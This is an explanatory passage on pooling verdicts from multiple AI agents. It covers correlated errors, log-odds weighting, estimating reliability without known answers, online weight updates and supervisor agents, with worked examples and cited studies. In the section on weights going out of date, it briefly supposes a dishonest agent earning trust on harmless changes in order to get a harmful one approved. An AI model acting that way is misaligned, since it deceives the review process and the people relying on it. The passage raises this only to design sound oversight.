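A better way of combining the votes would not get below this limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives the same expression for the best possible rule, assuming that the agents are equally accurate, that all correlations between them are equal, and that there are as many good cases as bad ones.

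Correlation weakens unanimity even more. Suppose the five code reviewers from earlier, who each approve 80% of good changes and 25% of bad ones, have a latent correlation of 0.6 on both. In Li and Hai's model, all five then approve 5.4% of bad changes, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. All five also approve 55% of good changes, up from 33%. Five approvals therefore multiply the odds that a change is good by about 10, compared with 336 for independent reviewers.

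The correlation matters most when false acceptances do great harm. At κ = 100, the unanimity rule has an expected loss of 0.77 if errors are independent but 5.9 with this correlation, while refusing every change has an expected loss of 1. A company that ignored the correlation would choose unanimity as the cautious option and have almost six times the expected loss of approving nothing. At that κ, no vote count from these five reviewers is enough evidence to justify approval.

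### What Li and Hai measured

A latent correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In Li and Hai's experiment, the average latent correlation among open-weight models from different families was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Each of the 28 models judged every item four times, once with randomness turned off and three times with some randomness. The averages exclude pairs in which a model approved or rejected nearly everything, because such votes vary too little to estimate a correlation.

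Repeated samples from one model made nearly identical errors, with a median latent correlation of 1.00. Taking a majority vote of three such samples reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average. Asking the same model several times is an easy way to form a panel, but for approve-or-reject verdicts it comes close to counting one vote three times. Choi and colleagues, however, got a large gain from five copies of one model on arithmetic. The difference may be that slips in a long calculation vary between attempts, while a misjudgement of finished work tends to recur.

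Even so, measuring the correlations improved the choice of threshold only slightly. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 with a simple majority, 52.50 with thresholds that assumed independence and 50.77 with thresholds that accounted for the correlations. The last two results differ by only 1.73, even though the two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases.

That gain is small partly because the experiment stopped at κ = 4. At higher values, the false acceptances missed by assuming independence matter more, as the five reviewers illustrate, so measuring correlation is probably more useful where mistakes are dangerous. Li and Hai also show that, in theory, unanimous approval can be a bad sign if agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, because it may mean that a bad case has fooled every agent. A company should therefore estimate the correlation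 separately for good and bad changes.

### Cases that every model gets wrong

If every agent answers a question wrongly, no rule that picks one of their answers can be right. The share of such questions therefore limits the accuracy of voting, weighting and any supervisor that only selects an answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this share for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%), so no selection rule could have scored above 94.8%.

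Chen also proved that correlations between pairs of agents cannot determine this ceiling. Suppose, for example, that two groups of three agents face four equally common kinds of question. In the first group, all three agents fail on the first kind, and a different agent fails alone on each of the other kinds. In the second group, no agent fails on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the other kinds. In both groups, every agent is wrong half the time and any two agents' errors are uncorrelated, so the formula gives each group three effective votes. But the majority is right 75% of the time in the first group and only 25% in the second. All three agents fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first group and never in the second.

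In Chen's maths data, all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the problems. That rate is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model like Li and Hai's predicted only about 2% with the correct latent correlation of 0.78. Mistakenly using the correlation between recorded errors, 0.53, would have lowered the prediction to 0.16%.

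A majority vote can score well below the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

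Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer and that no unsupervised rule can recover it. The 98.4% is weak evidence that the group knows the answer, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. Shared failures are easier to see when models have no options to guess from. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions in free-response form, every model was wrong on 12.7% of them.

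The legal vote also compares better with a typical member than with the best one. The 15 models averaged about 75%, nearly ten points below the vote, and only four of them beat it. Weak models also lowered the vote's accuracy, because a model that was right 58% of the time counted as much as one that was right 90% of the time. A company with enough past cases to identify its best reviewer may do better using that reviewer alone, though a vote still helps if the company cannot tell its reviewers apart.

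### Choosing members that fail differently

These results leave room for a better panel. At the average correlation in Kohli's panel, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and halving the correlation would raise that to about 3.5. Picking judges from different companies may not be enough, since the three most correlated pairs in the panel each combined judges from different model families. Removing one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

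In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found a way to choose members without knowing which questions they get wrong. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shorten two models' answers together. Answers with a similar structure compress well together. After correcting for length and the characters used, they treated pairs of models whose answers compressed poorly together as diverse.

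They then formed five-member panels on ten benchmarks and compared the 200 most diverse with panels of similar ability. A panel gave an answer only if at least three members agreed. The diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for the others, though the reduction could plausibly be as small as 0.35 or as large as 2.2. They also gave more correct answers, 72.4 per 100 against 71.6.

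The benefit depended on the threshold. When four of the five members had to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions, but their answers were no more reliable. A company that already uses a strict threshold may therefore gain little from a diverse panel and get more refusals. Tieman and Markou attribute the modest effect partly to how similar today's models are, which leaves little diversity to select. They tested questions with fixed answers, so the result may not carry over to agents that use tools and build on one another's work.

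Diversity also has to compete with plain accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates a and b, with correlation r between their errors, the joint rate is

a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

If two reviewers each accept 25% of bad changes and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.36, they both accept the same bad change 13.0% of the time. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 11.1%. Keeping r at 0.36 but lowering each reviewer's own rate to 20% reduces it to 9.8%. Replacing a reviewer with a weaker one whose errors are less correlated with the other's can easily make the panel worse.

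Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open-weight models. They used probes, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint false acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

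A different source of evidence is a more promising kind of diversity. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, took panels of language models that judged code and replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program's tests. The effective number of votes hardly changed, but in cases that a single vote decided, accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points across three main set-ups. Replacing one vote cannot change a result with a wider margin, so the tests made no difference when the judges strongly agreed on the wrong verdict. To catch those errors, a company would have to let a failed test block the code change regardless of the vote.

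## Weighting votes by reliability

Weak models made the vote on Colombian law less accurate because each of their votes counted as much as the best model's. A weighted vote can give more weight to the more reliable agents, and the option with the largest total weight wins. If the agents' errors are independent, a short formula gives the best weights, but finding out how reliable each agent is is harder.

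### The best weight for an independent vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, which are equally likely before anyone votes. Agent i is right with probability p_i whichever answer is correct, and the agents' errors are independent. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of "yes" after the vote. They start at 1 to 1, and each vote multiplies them by a factor. A "yes" from agent i is p_i/(1 − p_i) times as likely when "yes" is correct as when "no" is correct, so it multiplies the odds by that number. A "no" divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and each agent's vote then adds or subtracts a fixed weight:

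w_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i)).

If the "yes" voters have more total weight than the "no" voters, "yes" is the more probable answer. Weighted voting therefore gives the more probable answer for every possible set of votes, so no other rule can be right more often. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) extended the analysis to voters who influence one another.

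With natural logarithms, an agent with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, and one with 50% accuracy, the same as a coin flip, gets zero. An agent that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite answer.

Suppose three agents have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. Under equal votes, all three are right 32.4% of the time and exactly two are right 46.8% of the time, so the majority is right 79.2% of the time. Under optimal weights, the two weaker agents have a combined weight of 0.81 and cannot outvote the best agent, which has a weight of 2.20. The best agent therefore decides alone, and the panel is right 90% of the time. In larger panels, the other agents can still overrule the best one.

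| Accuracies of the agents | Equal votes | Best agent alone | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 90%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| 90%, 90%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 92.7% |

In the second panel, the four weaker agents have a combined weight of 3.39, so they overrule the best one only when all four disagree with it. The third panel is Shapley and Grofman's example. Its two strong agents decide whenever they agree, and the three weak ones break the tie when they don't.

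The exact weights often don't matter. In the third panel, weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 produce the same decisions as the logarithms, because the same groups of agents still win. But a small change in accuracy can change the best rule. With accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best agent should decide alone. If the weakest agent improves to 65%, a simple majority vote becomes optimal.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the formula to questions with K possible answers:

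w_i = log((K − 1) × p_i / (1 − p_i)).

On a question with four options, an agent that is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight of 0.69, because random guessing is right only 25% of the time. Agreement also becomes stronger evidence as the number of options grows, because independent agents are less likely to pick the same wrong answer by chance. With six or more options, two 60% agents that agree outweigh the 90% agent.

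That last result is too optimistic for language models, which tend to choose the same wrong option. Ai and colleagues shuffle the option labels so that each agent's errors fall evenly on A, B, C and D, but two agents can still choose the same wrong answer, whatever its letter. The formula also implies that equal votes are optimal when all agents are equally accurate, so weighting cannot improve a panel of identical copies.

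### Different weights for approvals and rejections

A code reviewer's error rates on good and bad changes usually differ, so its approval and its rejection need different weights. As with equal reviewers, each verdict multiplies the odds that a change is good, but each reviewer now has its own multipliers. The company should still accept the change when the product of the verdicts' multipliers is at least κ, the ratio of bad to good changes multiplied by the relative harm of a false acceptance.

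Suppose four ordinary reviewers each approve 80% of good changes and 25% of bad ones, while a security specialist approves 90% of good changes and 5% of bad ones. An ordinary reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a change is good by 3.2, and the specialist's multiplies them by 18. If κ is 100, the best rule accepts a change only if the specialist and at least three of the others approve, which gives the specialist alone a veto.

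If errors are independent, this rule accepts 73.7% of good changes and 0.25% of bad ones, for a loss of 0.52. The best equal-vote rule for the same five reviewers is unanimity, which accepts 36.9% of good changes and 0.02% of bad ones, for a loss of 0.65. Weighting lets the company accept twice as many good changes while accepting slightly more bad ones. The benefit depends on knowing that the specialist accepts only 5% of bad changes.

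### Weights from a scored record

The most direct way to estimate reliability is to test each agent on past cases with known answers and put its accuracy into the formula. However, an agent that gets every case right receives an infinite weight, even if it was tested on only five cases.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, derive a smoothed weight for an agent that was right in k of m cases:

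w = log((α + k) / (β + m − k)).

α and β work like imaginary right and wrong answers added to every agent's record. If both are 1, an agent that was right in 5 of 5 cases gets a weight of 1.79, and one that was right in 95 of 100 gets 2.77, so the longer record counts for more.

A lucky agent can still get most of the weight when records are short. Suppose three agents are each right 75% of the time, but in a test of ten cases one scores 10 and the others score 7 each. With α and β at 1, the lucky agent's weight is 2.40 and the other two have 1.39 together. The lucky agent then decides alone and is right 75% of the time, whereas an equal vote would have been right 84.4% of the time. If the company has reason to expect about 75% accuracy, it can set α to 15 and β to 5. The weights become 1.61 for the lucky agent and 2.02 for the other two together, so the majority decides again.

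In Berend and Kontorovich's simulations of five experts, the smoothed weights did best when records were very short. In one simulation, the unsmoothed formula did best from about 13 cases per expert. In another, where the accuracies varied at random, the smoothed weights did best throughout, and the unsmoothed formula needed about 60 cases to beat a cruder weight, accuracy minus one half.

Estimating how often a reviewer makes dangerous errors takes a longer record because bad cases are rare. A reviewer that accepts 5% of bad changes has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 of them. Its record would then look flawless, and without smoothing, its approval would override every objection.

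Weighting votes by past performance has produced only small gains with current models. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, compared voting rules for nine models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on six tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Equal votes averaged 86.38%, and votes weighted by past performance averaged 86.61%. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, used log-odds weights for 17 models that answer questions about images and gained between 0.2 and 0.45 percentage points on three tests. Even these gains may be overstated, because Bugaud calculated the weights from accuracy on the test questions themselves. Kohli weighted nine judges by accuracy and gained only 0.2 points.

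Weighting can do little when the agents are similar in accuracy or make the same mistakes, but a record of their reliability can still save money. Liu and colleagues questioned the most reliable agents first and stopped as soon as five of the nine agreed. This gave the same answers as an equal vote of all nine, using 6.1 agents per question on average. Most of that saving came from stopping early, since questioning the agents in random order needed 6.5.

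Reliability also depends on the task. In Bugaud's data, the model LLaVA-NeXT was the most accurate of the 17 on GQA, which tests reasoning about scenes, but 15th on TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures. A single weight for both tasks would be badly wrong on at least one of them. Separate weights fix this, but each is estimated from fewer cases and so has more random error. A company might start with one weight per reviewer and add separate weights, for example for security and performance, only when it has enough cases of each kind.

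### Estimating reliability without known answers

Often nobody has scored enough past cases. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates reliability from the votes alone. A simple version works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each agent's reliability by how often it gives the provisional answers.
3. Turn these reliabilities into weights, and use them to recalculate how probable each answer is.
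4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, giving each possible answer credit in proportion to its probability, until the numbers settle.

How often agents agree with one another gives information about their accuracy. An agent with accuracy p has skill s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect agent. If two agents err independently on questions with two possible answers, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their skills. Agents with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% have skills of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The best agent agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. An observer who knows only these rates can calculate the products as 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two products that involve the best agent and dividing by the third gives its squared skill, 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so its skill is 0.8 and its accuracy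 is 90%.

The calculation cannot distinguish this panel from one in which each agent is wrong as often as it was right before. Using it on questions with two options therefore requires assuming that the agents are mostly better than chance. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that this assumption is unnecessary with three or more options, provided that errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, and at least three agents do better or worse than random guessing.

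The method can go badly wrong when agents are related. If the two 60% agents are identical copies, they agree 100% of the time, and the same calculation puts their accuracy at 100% and the 90% agent's at 58%. The weighted vote would then follow the copies and be right 60% of the time, worse than the 90% agent alone. Correlated errors may also explain why Dawid-Skene lowered the accuracy of Kohli's panel.

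Rozza and colleagues had much better results with nine small open-weight models on 1,560 questions in mathematics, science, common sense and academic subjects. Counting how strongly each model favoured every answer, rather than only its top answer, raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points over majority voting. Adding weights estimated without known answers raised accuracy by another 5.5 points to 76.9%, which was 2.0 points above the best single model. Fitting the weights to known answers instead brought no statistically significant advantage.

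The 5.5-point gain from weighting is far more than Liu and colleagues or Bugaud found, probably because the panel was so uneven. Its best member was about 12 points more accurate than the majority vote. A company that already uses only strong reviewers should expect a much smaller gain.

### Confidence, stated or measured

Weighting an agent by its track record gives it the same weight on every case of a given kind. Using its confidence on each case could improve on this, because an agent may be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The simplest approach is to ask each agent how likely its answer is to be right and use that number in the log-odds formula.

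Language models often overstate their confidence, and the formula magnifies the error. If an agent that is right 60% of the time reports 95% confidence, its weight is 2.94 instead of 0.41. It then outvotes an agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, weighting by stated confidence lowered average accuracy from 86.38% to 85.79% and did worse than an equal vote on all six tests. Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Roundtable Policy*, had mixed results with confidence weights. One set of nine models answered science questions and another set of nine wrote research proposals, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both sets. A committee of language models graded the results. On the science questions, an equal vote improved on the average single model by 5.02% and a confidence-weighted vote by 3.73%. On the proposals, the weighted vote did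 slightly better, with an improvement of 2.75% against 2.42% for the equal vote.

A developer can recalibrate an agent's stated confidence by grouping its past answers by the confidence it stated and counting how many in each group were right. If the agent was right on 150 of 200 answers for which it claimed 95% confidence, its next claim of 95% should count as 75%, which lowers the weight from 2.94 to 1.10. Liu and colleagues used the agents' stated confidence unadjusted, so recalibration might have changed their result. But recalibration only corrects the size of the weights. If an agent claims 95% confidence in everything, all its answers get the same weight, and the developer learns no more than from the agent's overall record.

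A developer with access to a model's internal activity can estimate its confidence without asking the model to state it. One method, LENS, learns to make this estimate from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. The developer can then turn the estimate into a log-odds weight. Commercial providers often do not give their customers this access, and the estimate, like stated confidence, needs to be checked against known answers.

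The probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers are often easier to get. Rozza and colleagues read them directly for multiple-choice questions. For mathematics, they sampled eight answers from each model and counted how often each answer appeared. They then multiplied each model's probabilities by its weight. An answer can win this way without being any agent's first choice. Suppose three equally reliable agents each give a probability of 0.5 to a different answer and 0.45 to answer C. Counting first choices produces a three-way tie, but C wins on total probability, with 1.35 against 0.5 for each of the others.

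### Ratings by other agents

Shapley and Grofman suggested that when experts have no track record, other experts could assess their competence. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) analyses a version in which judges estimate each expert's accuracy and weight the expert's vote by the log-odds of that estimate. Some recent systems use language models as the judges.

*WISE* (Cherian, Lohit and Peng, 2026) divides the work between solvers, which answer the question, and reflectors, which rate each answer 0 for wrong, 1 for unsure or 2 for right. An agent can do both jobs. The solvers may revise their answers over up to four rounds. An extended Dawid-Skene method then estimates how error-prone each solver and reflector is, corrects the ratings accordingly, gives later rounds more weight and selects the answer with the highest total.

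The table shows accuracy in four of the seven set-ups. The first three used 840 problems from children's mathematics competitions, many with pictures, and the last used visual puzzles.

| Models that answered | Equal votes | Dawid-Skene only | Ratings only | WISE (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 3 | 63.9% | 65.3% | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.1% | 62.6% | 59.1% | 62.3% |
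| GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 72.7% | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemma 3 | 57.3% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 59.8% |

The combined method beat equal votes by 1.2 to 4.2 points in these set-ups. Dawid-Skene alone did worse than equal votes in two of them, including the one with the strongest models. Ratings alone did worse than equal votes in the second set-up, where the raters included GPT-4o and Phi-4, both weaker at these problems than GPT-4.1. Poor raters can therefore cancel the benefit of weighting, and a company should check its raters against cases with known answers as carefully as it checks the agents they rate.

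Roundtable Policy keeps a long-term record of each agent's grades. A committee of language models grades each answer from −100 to 100 and gives an uncertainty for each grade. The system averages these grades for each agent and each type of task. For a new question, another model reads all the answers along with the agents' past grades and writes a final answer. The grades are not strictly weights, because the model that writes the final answer determines how much they influence it.

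This method improved on the average single model by 13.01% on the science questions and 11.04% on the proposals, compared with 5.02% and 2.42% for the equal vote. Much of the gain probably comes from letting a model write a new answer. Mixture-of-Agents, another method in the comparison, also combines the agents' texts but keeps no such record, and improved by 13.44% and 9.33%.

More rounds of grading led to better answers, but a record based on a single round made the result worse than the average single agent's. The graders ranked the science answers similarly but often disagreed about the proposals, so a high grade is weaker evidence of quality for a proposal than for a science answer.

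### Updating weights after each decision

Some systems make similar decisions repeatedly and later find out which were right. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, first published in 1989, needs no initial record. Every agent starts with a weight of 1, and the system chooses the option with the most weight behind it. When the correct answer becomes known, the system multiplies the weight of every agent that was wrong by a fixed number β between 0 and 1. (This β is unrelated to the one in the smoothing formula.)

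The table follows five code reviewers, A to E, through four cases with β = 1/2.

| Case | Correct verdict | Weight for approval | Weight for rejection | Decision | New weights, A to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | C, D, E: 3 | A, B: 2 | Approve (wrong) | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | Approve | A, C, E: 2 | B, D: 1.5 | Approve | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 |
| 3 | Reject | B, C, D: 1.25 | A, E: 1.5 | Reject | 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125, 0.5 |
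| 4 | Reject | A: 1 | B, C, D, E: 1.125 | Reject | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125, 0.5 |

An equal vote would have wrongly approved the changes in cases 1 and 3, while the algorithm wrongly approved only the one in case 1. In case 4, the leading reviewer was wrong and the other four narrowly outvoted it.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee that does not require independent errors. Let N be the number of agents, m the number of mistakes by the best agent and M the number by the weighted vote. When the weighted vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight belongs to agents that were wrong. Multiplying that half by β leaves at most (1 + β)/2 of the total. The total starts at N, so after M mistakes it is at most N × ((1 + β)/2)^M. It is also at least β^m, the weight of the best agent. Putting the two together gives

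M ≤ (m × ln(1/β) + ln N) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

For five agents and β = 1/2, this limit is 2.41m + 5.6. If the best reviewer makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the weighted vote makes at most 29, even though nobody knew in advance which reviewer was best. If the best reviewer makes 100 mistakes, the limit is 246, which is a weak guarantee. Littlestone and Warmuth also analysed a version that follows one agent at random, with probability proportional to its weight. With β = 0.9, this version makes at most about 121 mistakes on average when the best reviewer makes 100.

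*Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) defines an algorithm's regret by comparing its performance with that of the best available rule in hindsight. An algorithm with small regret can still make bad decisions if every agent is poor, and no choice of weights can correct an error that all the agents make.

The bound treats all mistakes alike, so the 29 could all be false acceptances. The algorithm also depends on feedback that companies often lack. If a company rejects a change, it may never find out whether the change was good, and it may discover a flaw in an accepted change only years later. Until then, the reviewers that approved the change keep their full weight. The company could reduce this problem by having people inspect a random sample of accepted and rejected changes and using the results to update the weights.

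Weights can also go out of date. If a developer upgrades a reviewer that has made many errors, the new version inherits a very low weight that it may no longer deserve. A minimum weight lets it recover faster. An undeserved high weight is more dangerous, because a dishonest agent could earn it on harmless changes and then use it to get a harmful one accepted.

### Counting related models once

Log-odds weighting treats every agent as a separate source of evidence, so it counts the same evidence five times when a panel includes five near-copies of one model. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and five identical copies of another are right 70% of the time. The copies have a combined weight of 4.24 against the better agent's 2.20, so they win every disagreement and the panel is right only 70% of the time.

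To correct for shared errors, Shapley and Grofman proposed in 1984 that voters who err together be grouped into a bloc with a single vote. Each bloc decides internally, and its vote is weighted by the log-odds of its measured accuracy. In the example, the five copies become one voter with a weight of 0.85, so the 90% agent decides.

Bugaud applied the same idea to the 17 image models, which came from eight families of related models. The largest family, Qwen2.5-VL, had five models. On VQAv2, a test of general questions about pictures, the average correlation between two models was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Family-level voting uses one weighted vote within each family and another between families. A softer version keeps all 17 votes but reduces the weight of models from large families. It divides each model's weight by the family's size raised to the power 0.4, which is about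 1.9 for a family of five, and multiplies the result by the accuracy of the family's best member.

| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| Equal votes | 86.25% | 85.67% | 63.72% |
| Log-odds weights | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| Family-level voting | 86.57% | 85.27% | 64.18% |
| Softer family correction | 86.87% | 86.07% | 64.33% |

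Family-level voting helped most where related models had outvoted a correct answer. On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the best model was right but the ordinary weighted vote was always wrong, and family-level voting recovered 26% of the score on these questions. But it lost 1.5 points on a much larger group of easy questions, where a small family's wrong answer sometimes won. Overall, it changed 404 right answers to wrong and 375 wrong answers to right.

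Family-level voting did worst on TextVQA. Bugaud attributes this to some weak families gaining too much influence and the Qwen2.5-VL models, the best at reading text, losing most of theirs. Qwen's loss of influence probably mattered more, because the log-odds formula already gives almost no weight to a model that is right about half the time. Family-level voting therefore loses when the largest family is also the best, and it has little to correct when the families are about equal in size. The softer correction beat ordinary log-odds weights on all three tests, but by only 0.17 to 0.31 points.

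Family names are only a rough guide to which models err together. The most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel came from different families, and Bugaud got better results on VQAv2 with a subset of 11 models after splitting the Qwen2.5-VL family by training method. A company with enough scored cases can instead group its reviewers by the errors they share.

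## A supervisor that decides between conflicting reports

A vote, weighted or not, uses only the agents' answers, while a supervisor can also read their reasons and check whether they are right.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a hub with spokes. A central agent splits a task among workers and combines their results. It may also give several workers the same job, as with the five code reviewers. Either way, it compares their reports and checks them against the evidence it has. Then it chooses one, merges several or sends work back.

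A supervisor that can write its own answer may be right even when every worker is wrong, which is impossible when choosing among the workers' answers by vote. But whoever uses the result normally sees only the supervisor's version, so they miss anything it leaves out.

### What checking can achieve

Suppose a supervisor divides a job into n parts, each worker makes an error with probability p, and a single surviving error spoils the whole result. This differs from five reviewers judging the same change, where the others can outvote one mistake. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a formula for this case. If the supervisor catches and repairs a share d of the errors, each part still contains an error with probability p × (1 − d). The job succeeds only if all n parts are free of errors, so it fails with probability

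1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))^n.

If a job has five parts, each with a 10% error rate, it fails 41% of the time when nobody checks the parts. A supervisor that catches 75% of the errors reduces this to 12%. When errors are rare, the failure rate is roughly n × p × (1 − d), where n is the number of parts, p is the error rate per part and d is the share of errors the supervisor catches. Doubling the number of parts therefore about doubles the failure rate.

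The formula assumes that workers err independently and that the supervisor is equally likely to catch any error. That is doubtful if the supervisor and the workers run on the same model.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor never introduces errors. Suppose the supervisor in the example also rewrites 2% of the correct parts into wrong ones and spoils 5% of jobs when it combines the parts. The failure rate is then 24%, twice what the formula predicts.

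A supervisor's false alarms matter more as workers improve. If each worker errs 1% of the time, a task with five unchecked parts has at least one wrong part 4.9% of the time. A supervisor that catches 75% of the errors but spoils 2% of the sound parts raises this to 10.7%, even if it combines the parts perfectly. Sending doubtful work back to the worker is safer than rewriting it, because a false alarm then usually only causes a delay.

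### Results on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured when supervisors help in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The 2026 version covers 260 configurations, which combine six sets of tasks, five ways of organising agents and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every configuration used the same prompts and tools and a similar computing budget. The table compares the average success rates of a single agent, a supervisor with workers, and separate agents whose outputs a program simply joined together. The paper reports some results only as percentage changes, so the figures marked "about" are converted from those.

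| Task | One agent | Supervisor and workers | Outputs joined without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

The largest gain over a single agent was 80.8%, for a supervisor in financial analysis. The largest loss was 70.0%, in Minecraft, when the outputs went unchecked. With a supervisor, the loss there was still 50.3%. Each configuration attempted only 20 software or command-line tasks, so small differences in those rows may be due to chance.

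The financial work was easy to divide because one agent could read regulatory news, another company filings and a third reports on operations, and the supervisor could combine their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. Supervised teams assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although the recipe took one quick search and every agent could already see the inventory.

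The study's most robust pattern was that extra agents tended to help less once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Newer models probably pass that level on many more tasks, so some jobs that benefited from a supervisor in 2025 may no longer need one. Supervised teams also took an average of 27.7 turns of reasoning per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

### What the seventeenfold figure measures

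Kim and colleagues also report that joining outputs without checking amplifies errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a supervisor. These figures can't be ratios of task failure rates, because a single agent already failed about 53% of the tasks and no team could fail even twice as often.

Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 and 4.4 from logs of the agents' work, as measures of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They also divided the share of tasks that a team fails by the share that a single agent fails, and put this task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The study's average success rates imply slightly lower ratios, 1.18 for joined outputs and 1.01 for supervised teams. Under the study's current definitions, 17.2 and 4.4 are not ratios of failure rates, although Banu treats them as such and finds them broadly consistent with the formula for supervisors.

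The comparison also provides little evidence on whether a supervisor is better than a vote, because the program that joined the outputs didn't compare them or count votes. Agents that discussed the task as equals had a trace-level figure of 7.8 and a slightly higher average success rate than supervised teams (47.7% against 46.3%).

Supervisors reduced some kinds of mistake. The rate of overlooking information established earlier in the task was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents and 8.3% for supervised teams. Contradictions also became less common.

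### How supervisors use the reports they receive

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark, RI-Bench, to test whether a supervisor weighs its workers' arguments or just sides with the majority. A success rate can't distinguish the two, because both can lead to the same decision. The researchers prepared the workers' reports in advance and changed particular features, such as which side argued in detail. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as supervisors in 12,392 episodes based on real court cases, scientific papers and parliamentary inquiries, and could open all the documents.

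The supervisors rarely repeated an error they could check. In the court cases, one lawyer's argument misstated a fact, usually what the lower court had decided, while the case record stated it correctly. The supervisor, acting as judge, repeated the error as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. The true rate may be lower, since human annotators confirmed the error in only 5 of the 15 such rulings in their sample. But the models may have remembered these US Supreme Court cases from training instead of checking the record. Most rulings also gave the correct fact without mentioning the lawyer's mistake, so a reader would not learn which source had been unreliable.

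Supervisors were much worse at judging the quality of opinions. In one test, they decided whether a machine learning conference should accept each of 118 papers. Three reviewers argued against the conference's real decision in generic terms, and a fourth defended it with specific points from the paper. Supervisors followed the generic majority in 20% to 71% of decisions, depending on the model. When the conference had rejected a paper, generic praise led supervisors to accept it 46% of the time.

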